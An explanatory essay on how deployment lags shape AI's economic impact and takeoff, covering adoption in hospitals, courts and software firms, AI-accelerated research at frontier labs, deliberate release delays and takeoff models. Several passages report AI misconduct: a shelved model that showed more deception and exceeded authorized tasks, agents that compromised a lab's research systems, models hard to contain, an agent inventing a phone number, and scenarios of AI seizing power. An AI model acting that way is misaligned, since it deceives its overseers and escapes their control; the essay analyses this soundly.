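Suppose a hospital needs three years to integrate a system and two more for trials and approval, so that L is 5 and s is 0.6. Agents that do the integration ten times as fast would cut the lag to 2.3 years, and infinitely fast agents would cut it only to two. With the same tenfold speedup, a software firm whose one-year deployment is 90% cognitive work could finish in about ten weeks. If the hospital had run trials and approval alongside the integration, the original lag would have been three years, and agents could have cut it by at most one year.

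Nobody seems to have measured s for real deployments, and it is probably the number the two sides disagree on most. Some delays that look like human habit may also be easy to remove by changing the product. As evidence of slow diffusion, Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. But the delay came from asking users to choose a model. In 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT to choose automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically.

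### A software firm, a hospital, a building site and a court

The value of s must vary widely between workplaces. The table separates the work an agent could plausibly take over from the delays that would remain.

| Workplace | Work an agent could do | Delays that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Software firm | Writing and testing code, connecting systems | Deciding what to build, winning customers' approval |
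| Hospital | Linking records, drafting procedures, monitoring accuracy | Clinical trials, legal responsibility, patients' consent |
| Building site | Drawing plans, scheduling, preparing permit applications | Physical work, inspections, planning permission |
| Court | Searching precedents, summarizing evidence, drafting rulings | Notice periods, hearings, a judge's authority |

At a software firm, almost everything is digital, and an agent can test its own work in seconds. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has written about 90% of its own code, and that this refutes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI products need large amounts of hand-written software around the model. The figure is strong evidence about code, at least at a company that builds its own tools. Kevin Scott of Microsoft thinks agents improve at programming so quickly because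 they get such fast feedback, and he warns against assuming the same speed everywhere. The blog post *AI Acceleration Has Natural Speed Bumps* makes much the same distinction between proofs, which a computer can check immediately, and new materials, which have to go into a testing machine.

Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute, advises hospitals to plan for workflow integration, staff training and continued monitoring of each AI tool, and to settle who is accountable for its risks. An AI agent could do much of the first three, but under current law it can't be the accountable party. It also can't make a disease progress faster, so a trial that measures survival after two years takes at least two years, though agents could shorten the design and recruitment stages. Doctors are willing to use AI for some tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which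 most doctors used it, many of them for tasks such as transcribing notes. About 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Models improved greatly over the next two years, so growth may have sped up since.

**Building site.** Better planning would help, because crews often stand idle waiting for materials or each other. But builders normally test concrete for its rated strength 28 days after pouring it, and an inspector has to check the wiring before anyone closes the wall. Even AI companies, which have the best models and urgently want more data centers, still have to hire builders. Citadel Securities counted about 2,800 data centers planned in the United States in early 2026 and noted that the work was raising employment in construction. Robots could eventually change this, and theahura points to the money now going into robotics. But someone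 has to manufacture, deliver and maintain them, so they will probably spread more like earlier machinery than like chatbots.

**Court.** Much of a judge's work is reading and writing, which AI could do in minutes, but s is lower than this suggests. The law gives each side time to respond and a right to a hearing, and people obey a ruling because a judge with legal authority made it. Agents could even make courts slower. Narayanan and Kapoor expect lawyers to use AI in an arms race, and if each side files ten times as many documents, the judge has more to read. Commercial disputes might move faster, because a contract can send them to a private arbitrator, who could rely on AI as far as the parties allow.

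These cases suggest that agents will shorten lags first in the industries that already adopt AI fastest, widening their lead over others. They also show that some of the delay is a choice. Parliaments could let software sign medical reports, for example, and patients could agree to it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as "as much a prescription as a prediction", and they think many limits on AI should stay outside its control. Anyone who shares their expectation that broad deployment will take decades is therefore partly predicting that societies will take this advice. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI’s impact?*, expects societies to resist at least enough to cause such a delay. He argues that society has more inertia than in earlier technological revolutions, and that this one could take a century.

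### Displacement by new firms

Slow firms would matter less if faster ones took their customers. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), a blog reply to Citadel Securities, accepts that old institutions adopt AI slowly but suggests that new firms could overtake them. Adoption statistics might then understate AI's economic effect. For example, a market might have one old firm, whose 100 workers each bring in $100,000 a year, and one new firm built around AI, whose ten workers each bring in $1 million. Only 9% of the workers would use AI heavily, but their firm would make half of the sales.

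Revenue of a million dollars per employee is plausible. Sequoia Capital's *AI in 2026* reports that many of the best AI startups earn more than that. But Sequoia invests in startups, and it was describing only the best ones. Revenue per employee also makes a firm look more productive than it is if the firm passes most of its revenue on to the company whose model it uses.

New firms take over faster when their advantage is larger. If the ratio of their sales to old firms' sales grows by a factor of g each year, they take ln(99)/ln(g) years to go from 1% of the market to half. That is about eleven years if the ratio grows by 50% a year, seven if it doubles and four if it triples. Very productive and very unproductive firms often coexist in the same industry, which the blog post presents as an opening for newcomers. But it is also a sign that competition has so far removed weak firms slowly,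 since otherwise the productivity gaps would have closed.

Displacement works best where new firms can enter easily. A few programmers can start a software company in a week, but a new hospital needs a building, licensed staff and contracts with insurers. Some institutions, such as criminal courts, can't have competitors at all. New firms also have to sell to old ones, whose purchasing departments may take a year to approve a supplier. Second Thoughts suggests that some newcomers might ignore the rules, as Uber did with taxi laws, or start in countries that have few. That could speed up deployment considerably, although an accident could bring lawsuits or a ban.

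### What agents managed in 2026

There is little direct evidence so far on agents doing integration work. In April 2026, a group of 17 researchers, including Narayanan and Kapoor, reported the most relevant experiment, in which an AI agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. They kept the app simple because they were more interested in the work other than coding. The agent had to sign the app digitally, post a privacy policy online, fill in Apple's forms and take the app through review.

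The agent succeeded after two errors, one of which a person had to fix. It forgot where the correct login details were, and it made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers. Building and submitting the app cost only $25 of the roughly $1,000 total, and most of the rest went on repeatedly checking the app's status. Once the agent had submitted the app, the pace depended on Apple's review process.

The researchers warned Apple a month before publishing because agents might soon submit thousands of apps. If Apple responds with stricter reviews, capable agents will have lengthened the wait for everyone. The experiment was a single attempt at a new app, which is much easier than connecting an agent to an old company's billing system. It also predates Claude Fable 5 and the stronger models that followed.

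Google made a bigger claim in May 2026, when it announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Narayanan and four colleagues pointed out that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines. Google had released neither the code nor the agents' logs, so outsiders couldn't tell how much the agents had copied from the many student operating systems online. Narayanan and his colleagues still counted it as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck. The demonstration provides little evidence about integration, because an operating system that nobody uses has no customers or old records to accommodate.

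AI companies' hiring may be more informative. OpenAI employs "forward deployed engineers", who help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere fit OpenAI's models into their work. In 2025, some were working directly with farmers. If agents become able to integrate themselves, companies like OpenAI should need fewer of these engineers per customer.

On the evidence from 2026, it seems most likely that agents will soon do most of the cognitive work of integration, while trials, building work and legal authority will still take years. Lags would then become much shorter in office work and modestly shorter in hospitals and courts. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing their view with that of people who expect superintelligence soon risks incoherence, because the two sides have different theories of how technology changes society, but there is nothing incoherent in expecting both of these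 things.

### What would change each side's mind

Narayanan told Cotra in April 2025 that he would be impressed by any real-world skill that an AI had learned mostly in a laboratory, such as planning a wedding or drafting a good legal complaint after talking to the client. He said an agent that could shop reliably would be "super convincing", even if it were too slow and expensive to sell, as would a general assistant that arrived in 2025 or 2026 and could send emails and book flights well enough for people to want it. He would also change his views substantially if AI companies began trusting AI to lead teams, make purchasing decisions and handle large sums of money.

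The App Store agent came close to some of this, but it invented a phone number, and mistakes like that make people reluctant to give an agent a credit card. Anthropic's agents already work far more hours than its employees do, but that doesn't mean they have authority over staff or money.

Narayanan and Kapoor's comments on self-improving AI have shifted somewhat. In September 2025 they wrote that researchers were nowhere near it and that it couldn't overcome limits that lie outside AI systems. In a footnote they conceded that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that their framework holds unless something like self-improvement causes a sudden break, and that people should take the possibility seriously. He still thought no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November,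 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organization that will study self-improvement, the pace of diffusion and its bottlenecks. They continue to expect human and organizational change to set the pace. But they seem to accept that a better AI could remove some of the limits, because if every important limit were outside the AI, self-improvement would make no difference to the lag and would not threaten their thesis.

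Their best-known opponents wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement from November 2025, they say they also expect continuous progress, but with a rapid acceleration around the time AI automates AI research. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, an earlier reply from their side, puts the start of self-improvement 2 to 10 years away and predicts that the resulting models will make claims about what AI can't do irrelevant. If self-improvement hasn't started by 2035, that would count against them. If it did happen but hospitals and courts still took decades to change, only their forecast about the technology itself would have been right.

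Other critics focus on AI's eventual effects more than on the lag. *AI is Not Normal Technology* allows that Narayanan and Kapoor "might be completely right about diffusion" and are probably closer to right than wrong about the job market of 2035, but argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about how important AI will eventually be. theahura reduces the whole dispute to whether AI can come to do everything people can do. The answer may determine whether jobs survive in the long run, but not how long the change takes. For example, even if an AI could do all of a judge's work, nobody would have to obey its rulings until a new law required it.

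## Use inside AI companies

An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model runs. Researchers use it to write code, run experiments and interpret the results. If this helps them build a better model sooner, they can then use that model to build the next one. People in the field call this loop recursive self-improvement (RSI). Amodei (2026) describes RSI as a spectrum in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. At one end, models do mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data, as they have for years at Anthropic, which Amodei runs. At the other end, a model would build its successor without human involvement, which no model can do yet.

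### Why a few adopters are enough

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research can run at full speed once they adopt it, even if hospitals and law firms have not. These companies also face the fewest obstacles to adoption. Their staff understand the models and can retrain one that does a job badly. Most of the work is already digital, and researchers can often tell within hours whether an idea helped. Government rules mostly concern a model's release, so few outsiders have to approve its use before then.

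Generative AI assisted about 6% of American work hours in spring 2026. At OpenAI in October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day, eight times the $300 that some Apple engineers are reportedly allowed to spend. The $2,400 is based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, and running its own models presumably costs it less. Running time also doesn't measure how much of the output was good.

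### The assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

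METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR settled on "around twice" for well-specified tasks but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

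Establishing that AI caused the speed-up is harder. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably played a part in late 2025. Readers can't check this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

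A pseudonymous writer proposed a rival explanation in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts. OpenAI's pace of progress on the same kind of index roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length. Coding agents were too weak then to have been the cause. Anthropic's pace doubled about a year later, and the increase looks much the same, so Anthropic may have been getting the same one-time benefit from reasoning training.

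This seems a serious alternative explanation for the original jump, and it is consistent with METR's doubts about late 2025. It less clearly explains why progress was still fast in October 2026, which METR attributes mostly to AI. A one-time change in training methods should move progress to a new, steady rate, while a working feedback loop should make the rate keep rising.

Anthropic's own public estimate was lower. In August it wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic called it plausible that the speedup had passed 2, but thought its central estimate, just below 2, was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk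 Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

That threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Anthropic counts it as met if the company observes or expects such a pace and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. She now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

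### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has published figures on individual tasks but no single estimate of its overall speed. In September, it announced in the first of two reports titled *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

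The second *Research acceleration* (2026), from November, covers how often agents finish the tasks researchers give them. The Rundown AI gives the estimates for work completed without human intervention.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Some of the improvement may come from people learning what to delegate, since the mix of tasks also changed and success varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. When failures are easy to spot, a researcher can start four agents at once and keep the work that succeeds.

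By Anthropic's own measure, which isn't comparable with others, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction, under supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind this figure.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reached a different conclusion in October, finding "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although some parts of the work were becoming automated. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more compute and organizational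 investment.

A few weeks after the October report, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026) presents this as his explanation for Gemini's recovery, after the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in August that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory. He may have used the term loosely, to include any help from AI in building models, or the laboratory's use of AI may have changed since the report. He also had a reason to sound impressive after a year of bad reviews. The October report is better evidence about the period it covers because it rests on measurements.

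If Google DeepMind has equally good tools but no measurable speed-up, a strong model is not enough to make the loop run quickly. But Google's agents may have been weaker for most of the year, since Argon was its first large model in over seven months. The three companies also measure different things, so ranking them by speed would be unwise.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do. For the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times what OpenAI saw in its own work and 41 times what Google saw. This gap is a good reason to distrust forecasts based on test scores, and METR itself is unsure how far progress on well-specified tasks carries over to messier work. Research may still have sped up, because a researcher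 who can hand over many shorter tasks may get much more done.

### What still takes time inside the companies

The amount of work agents do can grow much faster than models improve. Cotra explains why with an example in which larger training runs and better methods each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If training compute grows only as before, doubling the total from two units to four requires three units from better methods, so researchers have to find them three times as fast.

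Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, a simple model is:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labor × computing power for experiments)

With computing power unchanged, tripling the rate requires nine times as much labor. Cotra rounds this up to about ten because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Some Anthropic employees informally put the boost at about twelvefold, but self-reports are poor evidence. Reviewing an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff in May, METR (2026) thought it provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. The tenfold figure also depends on weighting labor and experiments equally. If experiments matter more, the same speedup would need a larger boost.

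As in other firms, faster coding helps only as far as the rest of the work keeps up. Readers of an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR pointed out that if researchers used to spend half their time on code, even instant coding could only double their output. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up only a tiny fraction of what its agents wrote. In the six months before its September report, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents successfully completed needed at least one human intervention.

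People also have to decide which results to believe. In November, OpenAI's researchers complained about agents' judgment and about "AI slop". Checking many results can take a lot of work. OpenAI released a large set of AI-written mathematical results on October 6, withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. An error in a machine learning experiment can be harder to catch, because a computer can't check the conclusion the way it can check a formal proof.

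Some of these limits are loosening. Interviewees said that people came up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's agent helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Fewer OpenAI researchers now ask other teams for technical help, and one team has stopped holding help sessions because attendance fell. METR reports that AI can't yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this assessment because Anthropic removed METR's details on bottlenecks.

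### Release lag and withheld models

The release lag is the time between a model becoming usable inside the company and its general release. In the best-known older case, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, about seven months later, after a long period of testing and safety work. Having GPT-4 early gave OpenAI's researchers only a modest advantage, because it couldn't carry out long research tasks. Seven months of early access to a model that can do half a day's research would be far more valuable.

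Release has also become more gradual. On September 30, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index, but only selected users could try it, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Two days earlier, Reuters had relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November instead.

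GPT-6.1 Astra has no release date, so any average release lag leaves it out. A company that shelves a release can still use the model internally. Axios reported on November 24 that OpenAI and Anthropic both had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that their company could safely release its strongest models, and some were discussing whether to keep future ones for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

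The Axios report relies on insiders, but Anthropic's scores also suggest a gap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the scores of public models alone could be read as a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with no other change of pace. Adding unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that reading much harder to defend. Public models alone still show fast progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for METR and concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

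In the summer of 2026, government requests held up model releases by days or weeks. The companies' own safety standards now seem likely to cause longer delays. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, with no fixed end date. Such a pause lengthens the release lag but doesn't slow research unless the company also limits what its own staff can do with the model.

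### Deliberate delays

Anthropic is experimenting with such a limit. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work to make future models more capable. This adds a lag where AI companies normally have almost none, and gives Anthropic time to study a model before it starts to help develop its successor. Amodei wants a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more capable models.

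A wait slows the loop because researchers always work with slightly outdated help. If their pace is constant, this costs nothing after the start, since the older model is as useful as the new one. The cost grows when each model speeds research up. If AI is the only thing changing the pace and the wait is short, a rough rule is:

total delay ≈ w × ln(s)

Here w is the length of the wait and s is how many times faster research becomes while the rule is in force. A 14-day wait loses about 15 days if the pace triples and about 32 days if it rises tenfold.

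A more detailed model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, gives results of similar size. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the estimates are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. These estimates assume that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. A company that could exempt minor updates would lose less time.

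Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, or parameters. Amodei, the CEO, wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He had called for slower development in a September essay, before the delay was announced.

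Lifland estimates that this delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can spend the six weeks improving their methods with existing models, and the new model will benefit from those improvements when training starts. The company mainly loses the extra help the new model would have given during those weeks. If the new model would have made research 6% faster than the current one does, the company loses about two and a half days of progress over the six weeks (42 × 0.06).

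Amodei nevertheless called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Even if the delay hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives, a rival could use it to release a better model first and win customers. A commenter on the post says Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That could slow its progress more than the training delay, because fewer people would be working on capabilities.

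When a company restricts training on some models, it can move the computing power to others, as OpenAI did that summer. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. On August 7, it put further restrictions on its Astra model because of possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the total computing power that companies can use for AI research, which would leave them much less room to make such shifts.

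## How lags enter models of takeoff

A two-week delay inside an AI company slows the research that makes AI more capable, whereas a ten-year delay in hospitals mostly postpones AI's effects on patients while AI keeps improving. Some of the best-known models of takeoff leave out both kinds of lag, so anyone who uses them to predict AI's effects on the economy has to account for the lags separately.

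### Christiano's test

AI Impacts, a research group, notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom called takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries and fast if it takes minutes to days. But people seldom said exactly what would count as takeoff having happened. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

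This is slow only by comparison, since doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year and world output now takes about 20 years to double. Output would fail the test if its doubling time dropped from, say, eight years to one without a four-year doubling in between. Nothing like that has happened in modern history. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, none of the five doublings since 1913 took less than half as long as the one before it, and the four before those each took between a third and a half as long. Around the agricultural revolution, the doubling time plausibly fell to less than a quarter of what it had been.

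Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse version that would transform the world almost as much. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff at about a third.

The test measures output, so it concerns impact takeoff, and lags affect the result directly. If a company builds an AI that could double the economy in four years, the test is met only if firms adopt it and the doubling finishes before a stronger AI doubles output in one year.

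Takeoff could fail the test even if everyone adopted AI instantly. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* gives an example in which AI is a perfect substitute for people and its output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as people do to producing three times as much. Four years before that year began, AI produced 1/81 as much as people. If people's output stays constant, total output rises over those four years from about 1.01 to 2 times what people produce, just short of doubling. If people's output instead grows at an ordinary 3% a year, takeoff passes. If AI's output quadruples every year, takeoff fails even with that growth. AI can therefore improve at a steady rate and still contribute very little to total output a few years before it produces most of it.

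### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected Christiano's picture in a published discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He expected output to stay on trend until an AI ended the world, with no period of very rapid growth beforehand. Part of his argument is that a small improvement in an AI's design can cause a huge jump in what it can do, as a small addition to a nuclear pile can start a chain reaction.

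The rest of his argument is about lags. He pointed out that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and that the remaining delay is bureaucratic, so designing one in an hour would hardly help. An AI that could drive would still need permission to use the roads. Perfect translation would not open borders to workers, because language is only one of the barriers. He added that governments could already allow more immigration and house building if doubling the economy mattered so much to them.

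Christiano and Yudkowsky agree that weak AI is slow to deploy and that extremely powerful AI would be fast to deploy. They disagree about AI of intermediate power, which Christiano expects to take an intermediate time. Yudkowsky thinks many barriers to deployment will hold until an AI is powerful enough to bypass them entirely, and that such an AI would also be powerful enough to be extremely dangerous.

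Each view seems right about different kinds of work. In an office, the lag should shrink gradually as agents improve, but a somewhat better model doesn't change who has legal authority in a court. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. AI agents complete many research tasks that would take a person several hours, yet American productivity is growing at about its usual rate, as Yudkowsky would have predicted. But if the leading developers' revenue keeps growing at its recent pace, it will reach roughly 1% of world output by the end of 2027, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI barely affects the economy until the end.

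Yudkowsky also objected that the test measures the wrong thing. He argued that even if a company made a fortune from superhuman translation for six months, the AI that followed would be just as deadly. That seems a fair criticism of using output to measure danger, but the test could still be useful for predicting how the economy will change.

### Davidson's three years

Davidson's 2023 model of capability takeoff is more detailed. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* classes it as an endogenous growth model, meaning that technical progress results from what people and machines in the model do. The model combines earlier economic models of automation with a method for estimating the computing power needed to train human-level AI.

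The calculation divides a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more "effective compute" it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling either has the same effect. Davidson guesses that the distance is four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000), but thinks anything from one to eight is plausible. The speed is how fast the effective compute used in the largest training run grows as spending rises, chips get cheaper and algorithms improve.

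In a simple version of the model without any help from AI, effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so takeoff lasts eight years. Adding further obstacles lengthens it to about twelve. Letting AI automate part of the research and the economy cuts this to about five years. Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with different assumptions, and the median was 2.9 years. A tenth of the takeoffs took less than 0.8 years and a tenth took more than 12.5. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* gets nearly the same median from a rougher calculation, which divides a distance of 3.5 orders of magnitude by a speed of 1.3 a year.

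The result depends heavily on how hard human-level AI is to build. If training requirements are much lower, the median falls to 1.7 years. Progress since 2023 makes the lower requirements look more plausible, so three years may now be too long for a central estimate of capability takeoff.

The three years begin when AI could "readily" automate 20% of tasks, which already allows for a short lag. AI can readily perform a task if organizations would profit from adapting their software and procedures to it and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. Automating the task also requires enough chips to replace everyone doing it.

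This definition makes takeoff shorter. Jobs consist of connected tasks, so it is often hard to hand just a fifth of a job to an AI. Firms normally solve this by redesigning the job, but that can take decades. If they have only a year, an AI has to be quite capable before it can take over even 20% of tasks, and it then needs less improvement to reach 100%.

### What the missing lags would change

Apart from that year, Davidson assumes no lag between developing an AI and deploying it. The model does include some physical delays. A better algorithm can run immediately on every existing chip, but a better chip has to be manufactured, and the model tracks how many chips exist and how many are made each year.

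Davidson expects lags to slow capability takeoff, though they could also make AI's effects arrive closer together. Under his central assumptions, takeoff lasts five years if everyone uses AI immediately and still only 12 to 14 years if nobody uses it at all. Any realistic lag should give a result between these figures, probably closer to five, because the use that matters most is in AI research, where Davidson expected short lags. He expected the same in chip production, since neither field faces customers who distrust AI and regulators interfere less in both. AI companies' behavior in 2026 has matched his expectation for research.

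Slow adoption in the rest of the economy would slow the model's AI progress mainly by limiting spending on chips, since a larger economy can spend more. If AI raised world growth from 3% to 7% a year, Davidson would add four percentage points to the growth of spending on training. In the simple eight-year version, that would shorten takeoff by only about three months. This feedback gets stronger near the end of the full simulations. The median doubling time of world output is 8.4 years five years before AI can automate everything, and 2.4 years two years before. But Davidson thinks these growth rates are too high because the model has no lags.

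Adoption could matter more than this suggests, because investors also care whether AI companies can sell what they build. Davidson acknowledges that his model doesn't represent the incentives to invest. He instead assumes that investment surges once AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks. If customers took ten years to make use of those abilities, investors might lose patience, and training would slow.

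In his personal forecast, Davidson lengthened takeoff by about 30% to allow for lags in using AI for research, the time people need to change jobs, and the work of gathering data. He also raised the probability of a takeoff under one year by about ten percentage points, in case AI's abilities jump suddenly. The two changes roughly cancel at the median, which stays at about three years, but they widen the range. He gives a 10% chance that takeoff lasts less than 0.3 years and a 10% chance that it lasts more than 20.

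### The lag equation

The gap between two effects of AI depends on how the lag changes. Suppose a company builds one system at time T₁ and a more capable one at T₂, and that they take L₁ and L₂ years to deploy. The first has its effect at T₁ + L₁ and the second at T₂ + L₂. The time between the effects is therefore:

impact gap = (T₂ − T₁) + (L₂ − L₁)

The table uses Davidson's three years as the time between the two systems.

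| First lag, L₁ (years) | Second lag, L₂ (years) | Impact gap (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 8 | 10 |

When the lags are equal, their length doesn't affect the gap. If both systems had a fifty-year lag, their effects would still arrive three years apart. When the second lag is shorter, the effects arrive closer together. In the third row, the second system's effects arrive first, so society experiences the larger change before the smaller one.

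The last row corresponds to Davidson's forecast. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he expected about three years between AI that could do 20% of tasks and AI that could do all of them, but about ten years between AI actually being used for 20% of tasks and for more than 95%. Under the equation, this requires the last tasks to take seven years longer to hand over than the first ones.

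He gives plausible reasons for that. Workers and organizations that expect AI to replace them will try to block it, and people will be cautious about giving AI control over important decisions, such as government decisions, even with strong evidence that it is safe. But his ten years apply only if AI does what its developers intend. An AI that tried to take power against people's wishes would not wait for anyone to adopt it, and in that case he expects impact takeoff to be faster than capability takeoff.

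Better AI may shorten the lag for a given task, and firms that have already connected one model to their data can replace it with a better one fairly quickly. But the last tasks that firms and governments hand over to AI will probably be those with the strongest legal and political protection. L₂ could therefore be shorter than L₁ in software and much longer in government, and an average over the whole economy would hide this difference.

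The equation can also compare one system's economic effect with another's ability to do harm. An AI that can do harm as soon as it exists has a lag of zero. If it arrives three years after a first system that takes five years to deploy, the gap is 3 − 5 = −2, so the dangerous ability comes two years before the first system's economic effect. Davidson considers a negative gap of this kind plausible. He estimated a roughly 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to world output when it became able to disempower humanity. The estimate is much lower than Yudkowsky's argument implies, but Davidson called it especially uncertain.

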